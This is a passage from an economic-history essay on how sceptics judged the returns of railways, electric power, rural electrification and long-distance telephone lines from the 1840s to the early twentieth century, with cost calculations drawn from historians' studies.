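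McCulloch deserves little credit for the forecast, though. He had said since 1832 that railways would help the country and disappoint their shareholders, and he gave no cost or revenue figures from which an investor could see why 1846 differed from 1836. Lardner's calculation did include such figures, and it is a much better forecast even though he never stated its conclusion.

### Whether investors should have known

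Odlyzko calls the Mania a collective hallucination. He argues that by mid-1846 published figures were enough to show that the lines as a group could not earn what investors expected, and that investors ignored those figures. Two other studies give a more favourable picture of the investors.

In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) examined Parliament's lists of subscribers to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied only 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7 per cent. At least 30.6 per cent of the subscribers who lived in Scotland already owned shares in Scottish banks. Directors of established railways supplied 15.3 per cent of the total, and the promoters of new lines tended to back schemes that did worse than average in the long run. Promoters who were knowingly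 swindling the public would be unlikely to have invested so much in the weaker schemes.

The 1846 list names only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, so it leaves out the smaller investors of the peak months. Subscribers could also sell to less experienced investors. The Great Western Railway's surviving shareholder records show that women and inexperienced investors were more likely than others to have bought late and lost money. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to blame the Mania on the ignorance of inexperienced investors. It does not show that the merchants and directors had worked out the industry's total revenue, and their losses suggest that they made the same mistake as everyone else.

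Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, tested whether railway shares were overpriced by comparing the dividend yields of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries, allowing for risk, in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Based on current dividends alone, the railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. He found no significant overpricing after allowing for the next two years of dividend growth, but found it in 41 weeks after allowing for six years. He concluded that investors foresaw dividends about two years ahead and priced the shares sensibly on that basis. Average railway dividends kept rising until July 1847, then fell from 7.3 to 2.9 per cent of the shares' face value by the end of 1850.

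The disagreement is over whether investors could have foreseen that fall. Campbell says nobody could easily have predicted the potato blight, the crisis of 1847 or the number of lines Parliament would approve. His defence is strong for the summer of 1845, and Odlyzko agrees that the case against investors is less conclusive then. It is weaker for the autumn of 1846, when the approvals were public and Lardner's article was in print. Yet Campbell's index of established railways held steady through 1846 and began its long decline only in January 1847.

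Odlyzko and Campbell both cite the York and North Midland's committee of inquiry, which worked out what each group of lines earned. Parts of the network that Parliament had approved before the Mania earned 7 per cent or more, and those approved in 1846 earned less than 0.1 per cent. For lines approved in 1845, Odlyzko gives 4.15 per cent and Campbell 0.6 per cent. On either figure, the newer lines reduced the returns of a company that had paid dividends of 10 per cent.

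### Public gain and a wasteful network

The new lines cut journey times, which Campbell counts as a benefit to the economy, though not to the shareholders, who had paid for construction and lost money. But Britain could have had much the same service for less. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative to the British network of 1914 that needed 13,000 miles of line instead of about 20,000. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts Casson's estimate that this would have saved about 25 per cent of construction costs, or roughly 15 per cent of a year's national income.

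The railways could have been wasteful and still benefited the public, because Casson compares them with better railways, while a claim of public benefit compares them with no railways. Casson also argues that a modest change in government policy in 1845 would have prevented most of the waste. Odlyzko doubts this, because nearly everyone in the 1840s, including the prime minister, Robert Peel, admired "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between big cities and bypassed the towns along the way. Short trips were the main source of passenger traffic.

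The engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting of railway experts in 1852 that companies had wasted a great deal of money and might otherwise have paid larger dividends. He still thought government planners would have done worse, by laying rigid straight lines that missed many towns, and nobody at the meeting contradicted him. One engineer's opinion cannot settle what planners would have built, but Peel's enthusiasm for direct lines makes his view plausible.

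### The Union Pacific

The first railroad across the American West raised the opposite doubt, that a line useful to the nation could never attract private money. According to Mercer's *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads* (1970), nearly everyone believed that without government aid the pioneer western lines would fail, or at least would not be built for some time. Congress therefore gave the companies land and lent them money. The Union Pacific built its part of the route between 1865 and 1869.

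The economic historian Robert Fogel tested that doubt in a 1960 book, *The Union Pacific Railroad: A Case in Premature Enterprise*. He estimated that from 1870 to 1879 the railroad earned an average private return of 11.6 per cent a year without the aid, and a social return of 29.9 per cent. By these estimates, the sceptics were wrong about the returns to the owners as well as to the public. The owners kept almost two fifths of the social return, compared with the 7 per cent that Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate for all American railroads in 1890. The two studies use very different methods, however.

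Mercer found several faults in Fogel's estimates. Fogel's social return counts the gain to producers near the line but leaves out the gains to passengers and people shipping goods between regions, which understates the return. It also leaves out what the government lost by letting the railroad postpone interest on its loans, which overstates the return. Fogel also divided each year's earnings by the total spent on construction so far. A true rate of return discounts every payment and receipt over the life of the investment, and Mercer thinks Fogel's shortcut could match it only by chance.

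Ten years of good earnings from the middle of an asset's life also cannot show whether it repaid the money invested. In an earlier article, *Land Grants to American Railroads*, Mercer (1969) points out that railroad equipment lasted about 20 years and structures about 50, so a fair test of the original investment would run to the late 1880s.

Mercer also corrects a misreading by the economist Douglass North, who cited Fogel's estimates as evidence that the land grants had made the railroad worth building. Fogel had calculated the private return only without the grants, so his figures cannot show how much the grants added. He found the line profitable even without them.

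## Electric light and power, 1878 to the 1950s

Unlike the railway sceptics, who argued about traffic, the first sceptics of electric light thought physics supported their case. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* reports that gas shares plunged in both Britain and the United States when Thomas Edison announced a new electric lamp in 1878, then recovered. The electric light already in commercial use was the arc lamp, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. It gave 1,500 candle power or more, against about 16 for an ordinary gas flame, so it suited streets, theatres and factories but not living rooms.

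To light homes, Edison had to achieve what engineers called the "subdivision" of the light. According to Sciensity (2013), a blog that reprints an early account, this required running any number of lamps on one circuit, each giving a useful and economical light and working independently of the others.

### Preece's calculation

Early in 1879, William Preece, a leading engineer at the British Post Office who also doubted the telephone, published a calculation that he thought proved electricity from a central station could never replace gas in the home. That February he told a London audience that subdivision of the electric light was "an absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp, according to *Forty Years of Edison Service* (Martin, 1922), a history published by the New York Edison Company.

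Preece found that the power reaching each lamp would fall with the square of the number of lamps. The result follows from Ohm's law. Suppose a generator with a fixed voltage E feeds n lamps connected side by side. Each lamp has a resistance l, and the generator and wires together have a resistance R. Each lamp then receives the power

P = E² × l / (l + nR)²

When nR is much larger than l, doubling the number of lamps leaves each with about a quarter of the power. When l is much larger than nR, each lamp receives nearly E²/l, and adding another lamp barely changes that.

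Preece's conclusion therefore depended on lamps of low resistance. If the generator and wires have a resistance of 0.01 ohms, connecting 1,000 lamps of 1 ohm each instead of one cuts the power to each lamp by more than 99 per cent. Lamps of 100 ohms would each keep 83 per cent of their power. The 1-ohm lamps would do as well only if the generator and wires had a hundredth of the resistance, which would take about a hundred times as much copper.

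Sierra College's *Historical Note* explains that a lamp can draw the same power as a large current through a low resistance or as a small current through a high one, and that the small current loses less energy in the wires. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* treats the link between high-resistance lamps and parallel circuits as a key element of Edison's design. Edison also rejected the common belief that a generator's internal resistance should equal the resistance of the circuit outside it, an arrangement that wastes half the energy. He said his generators delivered 90 per cent of their energy for sale.

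The network still needed a great deal of copper. In the obvious layout, trunk wires branched out to each street like a tree and had to be thick enough to keep the far lamps as bright as the near ones. In 1880 Edison applied for a patent on a different layout, in which separate feeder wires ran from the station to points around the district and supplied a network of thinner mains. The voltage could then drop along a feeder without making one customer's lamps dimmer than another's.

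The biography *Thomas Alva Edison* (Harper Brothers, 1929) describes how lawyers in a later patent case compared the two layouts for an imaginary district of 36 city blocks. The tree layout needed 803,250 pounds of copper, which cost $23.24 a lamp, and the feeder layout needed 128,739 pounds, which cost $3.72 a lamp. Critics who said that the world did not have enough copper for Edison's plans had assumed the tree layout.

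Preece did give a reason for his "never", but it applied only to lamps of low resistance, and an inventor could redesign the lamp.

### Counting gas jets

Arc lamps did not much worry the gas industry. A witness told a House of Commons committee in 1879 that the lamps threatened only street lighting, about 10 per cent of output in London, and that his company's sales grew by at least 8 per cent a year anyway. Edison wanted the other 90 per cent, and one of his notebooks gives his object as the "exact imitation of all done by gas".

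Edison read back issues of the gas engineers' journals, then sent men through a district of lower Manhattan to count the gas jets burning at each hour until two or three in the morning. A house-to-house canvass followed, recording how many jets each building had, how long they burned and what the light cost, along with every hoist or machine that an electric motor might drive. The totals were about 18,000 gas jets, 90 elevators and 80 sewing machines, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a scholarly edition at Rutgers University.

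Like the railways' traffic takers, Edison's men counted the customers of an older technology. They also recorded when those customers used gas, which showed how much generating capacity the district would need at its busiest hour and how much would stand idle at other times. The canvass gave Edison the price customers paid for gas. Electricity had to cost them about the same, and he designed the lamps, wires and generators to meet that price.

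### Pearl Street's accounts

The station opened in Pearl Street on 4 September 1882. Edison had expected to pay about $10,000 for each of the two buildings, but the owners asked for $75,000 and $80,000. The Edison Papers put the cost of the property, station and network at about $300,000. Administration, interest, canvassing and patent fees brought the total to more than $500,000.

Sulzberger reports in *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* that the station's six generators could supply 7,200 lamps, but it began with about 400 lamps and 85 customers. The company charged nothing for current until early 1883, when the Ansonia Brass and Copper Company paid the first bill, for $50.40. Customers' bills were generally close to what they had paid for gas. By September 1883 the district had 455 customers and 11,192 lamps installed, more than three fifths of the number of gas jets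 in the canvass.

Even after the system was running, critics kept arguing that it could not pay for itself. In November 1882 an anonymous letter in The Sun, a New York newspaper, alleged that resistance in the long underground wires had cut output to fewer than three lamps per horsepower, and that the light therefore cost far more to produce than gas. The company's president replied that the station powered more than six lamps per horsepower, about the same as a generator in a customer's basement, and invited the writer to check.

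Martin reports that the company lost $4,457.50 in its first year, made a profit of $35,554.49 in 1884 and paid its first dividend, of 1 per cent for the quarter, in August 1885. Shiman writes that people believed the station lost money until the late 1880s. Both accounts could be right if the 1884 figure left out depreciation, since a yearly charge of 7 per cent on $500,000 would have used up nearly all of that year's profit.

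The first investors' return was poor on either account. To recover $500,000 over 20 years at a 10 per cent cost of capital, the station had to earn about $58,700 a year above running costs. Its 1884 profit was about three fifths of that. Edison had set a lower target, offering the station's manager, Charles Chinnock, $10,000 of his own money if the company earned 5 per cent on a valuation of $600,000, and he later paid it.

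### Britain and the price of gas

Britain had its own boom in 1882, when investors put large sums into new electricity companies through the stock market. Most of the business then stalled. By 1890 the United States had 235,000 arc lights in use, while Britain had only 700 on its streets. The United States had almost 2,000 central stations in 1891, and Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count.

Historians have often explained the difference by the price of gas. In 1883 a thousand cubic feet cost about 64 cents on average in Britain and 79 cents from London's largest company, compared with $2.25 in New York in the early 1880s. Shiman's figures for street lighting allow the costs of gas and electricity to be compared. A gas flame burned five cubic feet an hour, and one arc lamp typically replaced about five gas lamps. An arc lamp cost an American city about 5 cents an hour, and Shiman estimates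 that British companies should have been able to charge 4.3 cents, because coal and labour were cheaper.

| | American city, gas at $2.00 | American city, gas at $1.50 | London, gas at $0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gas flame for an hour | 1.0 cents | 0.75 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Arc light to replace it | 1.0 cents | 1.0 cents | 0.86 cents |
| Extra cost of electricity | none | 33% | 118% |

On price alone, electric light beat gas only where gas cost more than about $2 in the United States or $1.72 in Britain. British gas cost less than half that, and trials in British cities in 1882 also showed that electric light was more expensive. In the London district of Chelsea, the bid for electric lighting was double the gas bill. Many cities went back to gas as soon as their trials ended. The sceptics' calculation was therefore right for British street lighting in the 1880s.

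It was nearly right for the United States too, because American gas companies could have cut their prices. New York's seven largest spent about $1.18 to make and deliver gas that they sold for $2.17. Cheaper coal and labour explained only 21 cents of the $1.46 gap between New York and London prices. Shiman attributes 70 cents to higher profits and the remaining 55 cents to inefficiency and bribes. The New York companies colluded to keep their street-lighting bids high, and they had lost only about a tenth of that business to arc lamps by 1885. A critic who compared the costs of electricity and gas would have expected gas to win, but customers compared prices, and gas sold for well above its cost.

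American cities also paid extra for better light. An arc lamp gave about ten times as much light as the gas lamps it replaced, which the cost comparison does not account for. Most cities that adopted arc lamps paid 5 to 40 per cent more than for gas. New York at first saved 17 per cent, but by 1885 it was paying more than three times the cost of gas because it had asked for many more lamps. But Boston went back to gas to save 21 per cent. The trade journal Electrical World argued that electric light should sell as "a desirable luxury" rather than on low cost.

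British officials, by contrast, treated cost as the main question, and one London authority invited electricity bids solely to force down the price of gas. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 also discouraged investors, because it let local authorities buy out a supplier after 21 years. Shiman concludes that the price of gas contributed to the collapse but does not fully explain it. His evidence concerns arc lamps, so it applies less well to Edison's indoor lighting, which competed with gas on more equal terms.

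Many American investors also fared badly. Salesmen persuaded people in small towns to buy complete lighting systems despite too little demand, and many of the local companies went bankrupt. Even in 1890, New York State's 139 central stations had cost $31.2 million and took in only $4.2 million a year. Recovering that investment over a 20-year life at a 10 per cent cost of capital would have taken almost $3.7 million a year, leaving about $500,000 for coal, wages and everything else. Some stations were new and some of the recorded cost may have been inflated, but the industry as a whole was probably not yet repaying its investors.

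### Selling the idle hours

A lighting company needs enough generators for a dark winter evening, and most of them stand idle the rest of the time. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average output divided by peak output. Suppose a station and its wires cost $300 per kilowatt of capacity, and investors must get back 12 per cent, or $36, a year. At a load factor of 10 per cent, each kilowatt of capacity produces 876 kilowatt-hours a year, so the capital cost is 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 40 per cent, it is only 1.0 cent. A company can raise its load factor without any new invention by finding customers who use power at other hours.

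Before Pearl Street opened, Edison noted that the poorest districts for light were generally the best for power, and that selling both would even out demand across the city. According to the catalogue entry for Eaton's *Report from Edison Electric Illuminating Co (New York)*, the company's annual report of December 1884, the company was selling electric fans to raise demand in summer, when people needed less light.

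Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary and was at Pearl Street on opening day, took charge of the Chicago Edison Company in 1892 and made load factor the basis of the business. The obstacle was the flat price per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a shop uses one kilowatt of lamps for an hour a day, and a workshop runs a one-kilowatt motor for eight. Each needs capacity that costs $36 a year, which comes to 9.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the shop and 1.2 cents for the workshop. A flat charge of 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would recover the total capital cost, but it would undercharge the shop and overcharge the workshop, which might then keep its steam engine.

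Insull's tariff charged customers a high rate for the first hours of use at their own peak, which covered the capacity the company had to keep ready for them, and a much lower rate for everything beyond that. A meter devised in Brighton by the English engineer Arthur Wright recorded each customer's peak. Customers with long hours of use, such as factories and streetcar companies, could buy power for little more than the cost of producing it. If their peak came at a different time of day from the lighting peak, the same generator could serve both, which reduced the capital cost further.

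The same change took place in New York. Motors on Edison's system there had a total capacity of 3,807 horsepower after the system's first decade, 62,377 in 1902 and 392,704 in 1912. Across New York State, sales of power for motors rose from about $100,000 in 1890 to $2.4 million in 1902. Preece and the British gas managers had compared the cost of one electric light with that of one gas light, a method that could not account for a station spreading its capital cost over motors as well.

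Some investors lost money even though power became cheaper. Insull's holding company, Middle West Utilities, collapsed during the Great Depression. The magazine Asterisk reports that such failures wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands of shareholders.

### The sum for a farm

By 1930 nearly nine in ten American homes in towns and villages had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, according to *Electrifying Rural America* (2020), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Econ Focus*. Distance was not a technical barrier, since engineers could send power 100 miles by 1915 and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. But for the next 20 years most people in the industry doubted that farm lines would pay for themselves, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*.

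Kurtz, in *The Problem of Farm Electrification*, set out the arithmetic in 1926. Kurtz taught at Oklahoma A. and M. College and chaired the state's committee on the subject. A rural line cost at least $1,200 a mile and served about three farms in each mile, so each farm needed an investment of about $400, roughly five times the figure for a city customer. The yearly charges were:

- 8 per cent for the investors' return, including an allowance for risk;
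- 1.5 per cent for taxes;
- 4 per cent for depreciation;
- 4 per cent for operation and maintenance.

Together they came to 17.5 per cent of $400, or $70 a year, before the farmer had used any electricity. The average city household used about 25 kilowatt-hours a month. A farm that used no more would have had to pay 23 cents per kilowatt-hour just to cover the line. At the $2,000 a mile that some utilities quoted, the yearly charge would have been about $117. Companies that agreed to extend a line often made the farmers pay to build it.

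Kurtz left open the possibility that farms could pay, but argued that a farm had to use at least five times as much electricity as a city home. He hoped for 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cut the fixed charge to between 5.8 and 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. It was uncertain whether farmers would use that much. In an industry experiment near Red Wing, Minnesota, a six-mile line supplied 20 farms, ten of them equipped with almost every electrical appliance then on sale. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) reports that the ten farmers' operating costs fell as their electricity bills rose. According to Econ Focus, however, the electricity was free. If so, the experiment showed that farmers could find uses for power, but not that they would pay for it.

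### The utilities' offer and Cooke's reply

Morris Cooke, an engineer who advised New York State on power, distrusted the companies' figures and had a small staff work out the cost of labour and materials for a rural line from scratch. According to the REA, their study, published in 1933, found that lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. The trade publication RE Magazine says the study's lowest estimate was a total cost of $300 a mile. The REA's version is more plausible, because no later programme built lines for close to $300 a mile.

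President Franklin Roosevelt created the REA in May 1935 and put Cooke in charge, with $100 million to lend or grant. Cooke first hoped that private companies would do the work. In July their committee proposed using the government's loans to build lines at $1,356 a mile. In its letter, the committee called rural electrification "a social rather than an economic problem" and wrote that very few farms that needed power for major operations lacked it. At the time, 89 per cent of farms had no service from a central station.

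Cooke answered the claim that farmers were too poor with a survey of the Mississippi Valley, which found seven farms with cars and four with telephones for each farm with electricity. He also thought the companies' rates would be too high for farmers to use much power, and turned the proposal down. But the companies had a sound point about the cost of wiring a house and buying appliances. In 1936 Congress allowed the REA to lend for both, and Econ Focus cites a 2020 study by Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram that found this support crucial to the programme's success.

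The REA then turned to cooperatives, which farmers owned and ran. Its model was a cooperative in Alcorn County, Mississippi, that had been buying wholesale power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, since 1934. Many of its members were poor tenant farmers, yet they soon used more electricity than people in the town, and this helped pay for the lines.

### What a mile of line cost

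The REA's first nine projects, finished by the end of 1936, cost an average of $941 a mile. By 1939 the average was below $825. With stronger wire, lines needed 18 poles a mile instead of about 30. Engineers also removed the crossarms and standardised the equipment. Specialised crews followed one another along the road, marking positions, digging holes, raising poles and stringing wire, and on a good day they finished three miles.

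The cheap lines financed by the REA proved fairly sturdy in the winter of 1938, when eastern Iowa had the heaviest sleet storm in the local weather records. The storm brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles and broke telephone wires in over 200,000 places. The REA-financed lines had 200 wire breaks and one snapped pole, although about 17 miles of poles fell over and had to be put back up.

The cost per mile leaves out some land access and labour that a private company would have paid for. By 1941, cooperatives had persuaded landowners to grant more than a million rights of way for free. Local organisers were usually unpaid, and members often read their own meters. Customer density was no higher than in the utilities' calculation, since the REA was likely to approve a loan if a cooperative signed up three members per mile. One Georgia farmer who lived too far from the line moved his house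 for $50 because an extension would have cost him $165.

### Cheaper lines and cheaper credit

Kurtz's method can separate the two changes. The REA lent for 20 years at 2.88 per cent, according to Asterisk. The table replaces the 12 per cent that Kurtz allowed for investors' return and depreciation with 6.65 per cent, the capital recovery factor on those terms. It keeps his charges for taxes and maintenance and his assumption of three farms a mile.

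| Line and finance | Cost per mile | Fixed charge per farm per year | Charge per kilowatt-hour at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' line, private capital | $1,356 | $79 | 6.6 cents |
| REA line, private capital | $825 | $48 | 4.0 cents |
| Utilities' line, REA loan | $1,356 | $55 | 4.6 cents |
| REA line, REA loan | $825 | $33 | 2.8 cents |

Cheaper lines alone would have cut the fixed charge by 39 per cent, and cheaper credit alone by 31 per cent. A farmer in the REA's history paid $5 a month for electricity. At that rate, a farm would not have covered the fixed charge on a privately financed line at the utilities' estimated cost. With the REA's cheaper line and private capital, $12 a year would have been left to buy power, or one cent per kilowatt-hour at Kurtz's lower target of 100 a month. With both the cheaper line and cheaper credit, $27 a year would have been left. The utilities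 had overestimated the cost of a line by more than half. Correcting that would have made the better customers just about worth serving, and cheap credit made it possible to serve ordinary ones too.

Credit alone was not enough. The government had also offered it to the companies, but few applied, and those that did proposed rates that Cooke thought too high. Carl Kitchens, an economic historian, adds that the loan terms restricted what borrowers could do.

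Borrowers repaid almost all the loans, with a default rate below 1 per cent. The interest rate followed the government's own long-term borrowing rate, so the programme cost taxpayers little. The low default rate suggests that private investors had demanded too much compensation for risk, but the REA had also reduced the risk by supplying engineers, lawyers, bookkeeping courses and appliance loans. Farm incomes then rose sharply during the Second World War, which lenders could not have counted on in 1935.

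The share of farms with electricity rose from 10.9 per cent in 1935 to nearly half in 1945 and 96 per cent in 1956.

### The companies' side

The historian Richard Hirsh gives the utilities more credit than the usual story. In *Powering American Farms* (2022) he argues that they quadrupled the number of farms with service between 1923 and 1933, and that company engineers and agricultural colleges built up the knowledge that the New Deal agencies later used. Kurtz supports him, reporting about 100,000 miles of rural line and study committees in 22 states by 1926. Hirsh also points out that executives thought it wrong to make one group of customers subsidise another. Prejudice also played a part. Many city businessmen thought farmers backward, and Cooke himself at first expected the companies to do 90 per cent of the work because he considered it too complicated for rural people.

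Still, the quadrupling began from a small base, and the share of farms with service barely changed between 1930 and 1935. The Depression explains part of that, and weak competition may explain more. John Neufeld, an economic historian, argues that by the 1930s large holding companies controlled many utilities and felt little pressure to claim rural territory. Once cooperatives began to organise, some companies quickly built "spite lines" into the best parts of the areas the cooperatives planned to serve. These lines generally went to the wealthier farms, which suggests that the companies had known of customers who would pay, though some lines may have been meant only to keep a rival out.

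Farmers gained much more from electricity than the lines earned in revenue. Econ Focus cites an estimate by Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini that electricity was worth 24 per cent of a typical farm's annual income to its owner. They also found that the benefits exceeded the cost even in thinly populated areas. Asterisk reports that counties which got electricity early with the REA's help were still richer and more populous in 2000, and had higher employment, than neighbours that got it later. The counties that organised first may have had better prospects anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

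## Long-distance telephone lines and fibre, 1885 to 2002

William Preece, who had argued that electricity could never replace gas in the home, also doubted the telephone. When a House of Commons committee asked him in May 1879 whether the public would widely adopt it, he replied, "I think not." He suspected that reports of its use in America were a little exaggerated, and he said that Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind". Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints the testimony.

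Preece's remark was defensible on price, though it sounds complacent. According to *Troublesome telephony*, an article in the Science Museum Group Journal, the youngest telegraph boys in London earned 7 shillings a week, or £18 4s a year. Before 1891 a telephone subscription cost £20 a year in London and between £15 and £20 in most other towns. A boy cost slightly less than a telephone in London and slightly more in the cheapest towns, and he could also carry parcels. A telephone was also of little use until the people a subscriber wanted to reach had one too, and Britain's first exchanges did not open until August 1879. Two years later a Leeds solicitor complained that he could have visited nine out of ten of his contacts in less time than he spent trying to telephone them.

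Preece's forecast held up for about ten years. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, counts 194,966 telephones in the United States at the end of 1888. Britain's largest telephone company had 23,585 subscribers' lines after it absorbed its two main rivals in 1889. But Preece's employer, the Post Office, had helped hold the telephone back. It owned the telegraph, and in 1880 it won a ruling that a telephone was legally a telegraph. It then took 10 per cent of the telephone companies' receipts and, until 1884, confined each company to a few miles around one town. London had no telephone link to the north of England until 1890.

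Errand boys competed with the telephone only over short distances. Between cities, the main obstacle was the cost of the wire.

### Why distance was expensive

A telephone signal loses a roughly constant share of its power in each mile of wire, so the losses compound with distance. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the power to a tenth. *The Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony* (Shaw, 1944), a history by an engineer who worked on the American lines, puts the loss between New York and San Francisco in 1915 at 60 decibels in dry weather, so without amplifiers only a millionth of the power would have arrived.

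Thicker wire has less resistance, so it loses less of the signal. To deliver an equally strong signal over twice the distance, a company needs about half the resistance per mile, which takes twice as much copper per mile. Since the line is also twice as long, it needs four times as much copper in total. If the two lines carry the same number of calls, each call on the longer one has to cover the cost of four times as much copper.

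### Doubts inside and outside the Bell companies

American Bell, which owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents, created the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) in 1885 as its long-distance subsidiary. According to the Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, Theodore Vail left his post at American Bell to run AT&T. *Telephomania* (2014) describes long distance as far less important in its first 15 years than it later became.

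Vail had met opposition before. Casson relates in *The History of the Telephone*, an admiring account from 1910, that an early line Vail promoted with Rhode Island investors failed at first and was called "Vail's Folly". American Bell then planned a line from Boston to New York, with a double copper wire on 10,000 poles, at a cost of $70,000. "I wouldn't take that line as a gift," one Bell official said. Yet 23 calls a day would have been enough to pay for the line if each left a dollar after running costs, since recovering $70,000 over 20 years at a 10 per cent cost of capital takes about $8,200 a year.

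Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies opened, many in places Bell had ignored. By 1907 they had about 3.1 million telephones and Bell about 3.0 million. MacDougall recounts in *The People's Telephone* that the independents spoke of a "War for American Industrial Independence". They sold cheap local service and argued that few subscribers wanted to call distant cities.

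The figures largely support the independents. *Long Lines* (MacDougall, 2006) cites census data for 1907 that work out at 5.2 calls a day for each Bell telephone and 4.5 for each independent one, so customers with little access to Bell's long lines used their telephones almost as much. In 1923 one of Bell's own companies, Northwestern Bell, reported that 5 per cent of its subscribers made more than 95 per cent of its long-distance calls. But a service that few people use can still be profitable if those few will pay enough, and the independents did not entirely trust their own argument, since they built long-distance lines to keep up with Bell.

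Some of AT&T's directors made the same objection when Vail, who had returned as president in 1907, wanted a line across the continent. They agreed that it would be a good thing but believed it would not pay. Shaw takes the story from a 1921 biography, in which Vail answers, "Oh, well, if it is a good thing let's do it, anyhow". Twenty-five years after the line opened, *The Circuits Go Up* (Nance and Oram, 1940), an article in the company's own magazine, *Bell Telephone Quarterly*, conceded that immediate demand had given little sign that the line would justify itself economically.

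A calculation by Frank Jewett, an AT&T engineer, in December 1910 was much more useful than the directors' objection. He found that a line from New York to San Francisco without amplifiers would need copper wire weighing 774 pounds a mile, along with new insulators and coils. The four wires planned for the 3,359-mile line would have used more than 10 million pounds of copper. Jewett called the project economically unsound unless the company developed an entirely new kind of amplifier. With one, it could keep its existing wires as far as Denver and extend them to the coast with wire of the same thickness, which needed a little over half as much copper per mile as the 774-pound wire.

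Jewett therefore identified the input that had to change and explained how it might. He asked AT&T to hire physicists who knew the latest research on electrons, and the company approved the work in April 1911. The directors claimed that the line would not pay but named no input that could change that, so Vail could not use their claim to decide whether to abandon the plan or pay for research.

### Coils, amplifiers and shared wires

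The first large saving came from loading coils, which Michael Pupin of Columbia University developed around 1900. Coils placed at regular intervals along a line let the signal travel at a higher voltage and a lower current, which saved copper for the same reason that Edison's high-resistance lamps did. By 1906 a loaded wire about a tenth of an inch thick could carry speech around 1,000 miles, roughly as well as an unloaded wire about a sixth of an inch thick. The thinner wire contained 60 per cent less copper.

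Loading raised the voltage on the line, which increased leakage through wet insulators. AT&T removed the coils from its thick New York to Chicago wires in 1905 because they sometimes made the line worse. Loaded lines reached Denver in 1911, after years of work on insulation. Engineers also learned to run a third conversation over two pairs of wires by using each pair as one side of an extra circuit, called a phantom. That gave the company 50 percent more circuits from the same copper.

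AT&T needed an amplifier, or repeater, to extend its lines beyond Denver. The company already had a mechanical one, in which a telephone receiver drove a transmitter, but its moving parts distorted speech. In October 1912 the inventor Lee de Forest demonstrated his audion, a glass tube in which a small voltage controls a stream of electrons. It amplified weak signals well but filled with blue haze and failed at the strength that telephone lines required. Harold Arnold, a physicist whom AT&T's manufacturing arm had hired to work on repeaters, recognised that gas left in the tube caused the haze and that a better vacuum would prevent it. The improved tube entered commercial service a year later.

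The line to San Francisco opened to the public on 25 January 1915. Its repeaters restored 40 of the 60 decibels lost along the wires, so a hundredth of the power arrived instead of a millionth. In bad weather this loss roughly doubled, and staff had to adjust the repeaters by hand.

Cheap amplification soon made the coils unnecessary. By 1920 AT&T had removed all the coils from the line and was using 12 repeaters instead. Compared with loaded lines with fewer repeaters, the new line lost less of the signal, carried twice the range of frequencies, and cost less. The improved coils that the company had designed for the line served for only about five years. To recover their cost at a 10 per cent cost of capital, they had to earn more than twice as much each year as coils that lasted 20 years.

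Removing the coils also made carrier systems possible, which shift each conversation to a different band of frequencies so that one pair of wires can carry several at once. The coils had blocked the higher frequencies these systems use. Repeaters saved copper in underground cables as well, because signals could travel on thinner wires. In the cable between Boston and Washington, AT&T replaced some of the thickest wires with thinner ones and raised the number of circuits in one design from 99 to 117.

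### Prices and traffic

A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915, which MacDougall converts to about $376 in 2003 money. AT&T could charge so much partly because it had very few circuits. *Transcontinental Telephone Lines* (1939), a summary from Bell's laboratories, lists three telephone and four telegraph circuits to the Pacific coast by 1915. The later figures in the table come from a telephone company advertisement from about 1965, *50 years ago a transcontinental phone call took 23 minutes to complete*.

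| Year | Three-minute call, New York to San Francisco | In 2003 money | Telephone circuits across the continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | $20.70 | $376 | 3 |
| 1940 | $6.50 | $85 | not given |
| About 1965 | about $2 | not given | 24,000 |

The price fell by more than two thirds between 1915 and 1940, but MacDougall dates the real growth in long-distance calling to the Second World War, when many Americans used the lines for the first time. Traffic rose by more than 330 per cent between 1939 and 1945. War work and separated families probably explain more of that increase than prices do. The Depression had also held down demand in the 1930s, so neither period shows clearly how demand responded to price. Still, the San Francisco line had been open for about 25 years before long-distance calling became widespread, and investors heavily discount revenue that arrives that late.

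### Whether the long lines repaid their cost

AT&T also leased telegraph circuits on its long-distance telephone lines, and by 1906 that business was an important source of revenue and a reason to build more lines. The main commercial reward from the coast-to-coast lines came in the 1920s and 1930s, when radio networks paid to send programmes between their stations. The directors who doubted the line around 1910 could not have counted that income, because broadcasting did not yet exist. The sceptics of electric light had similarly compared lamps with gas and left out the demand for electricity from motors.

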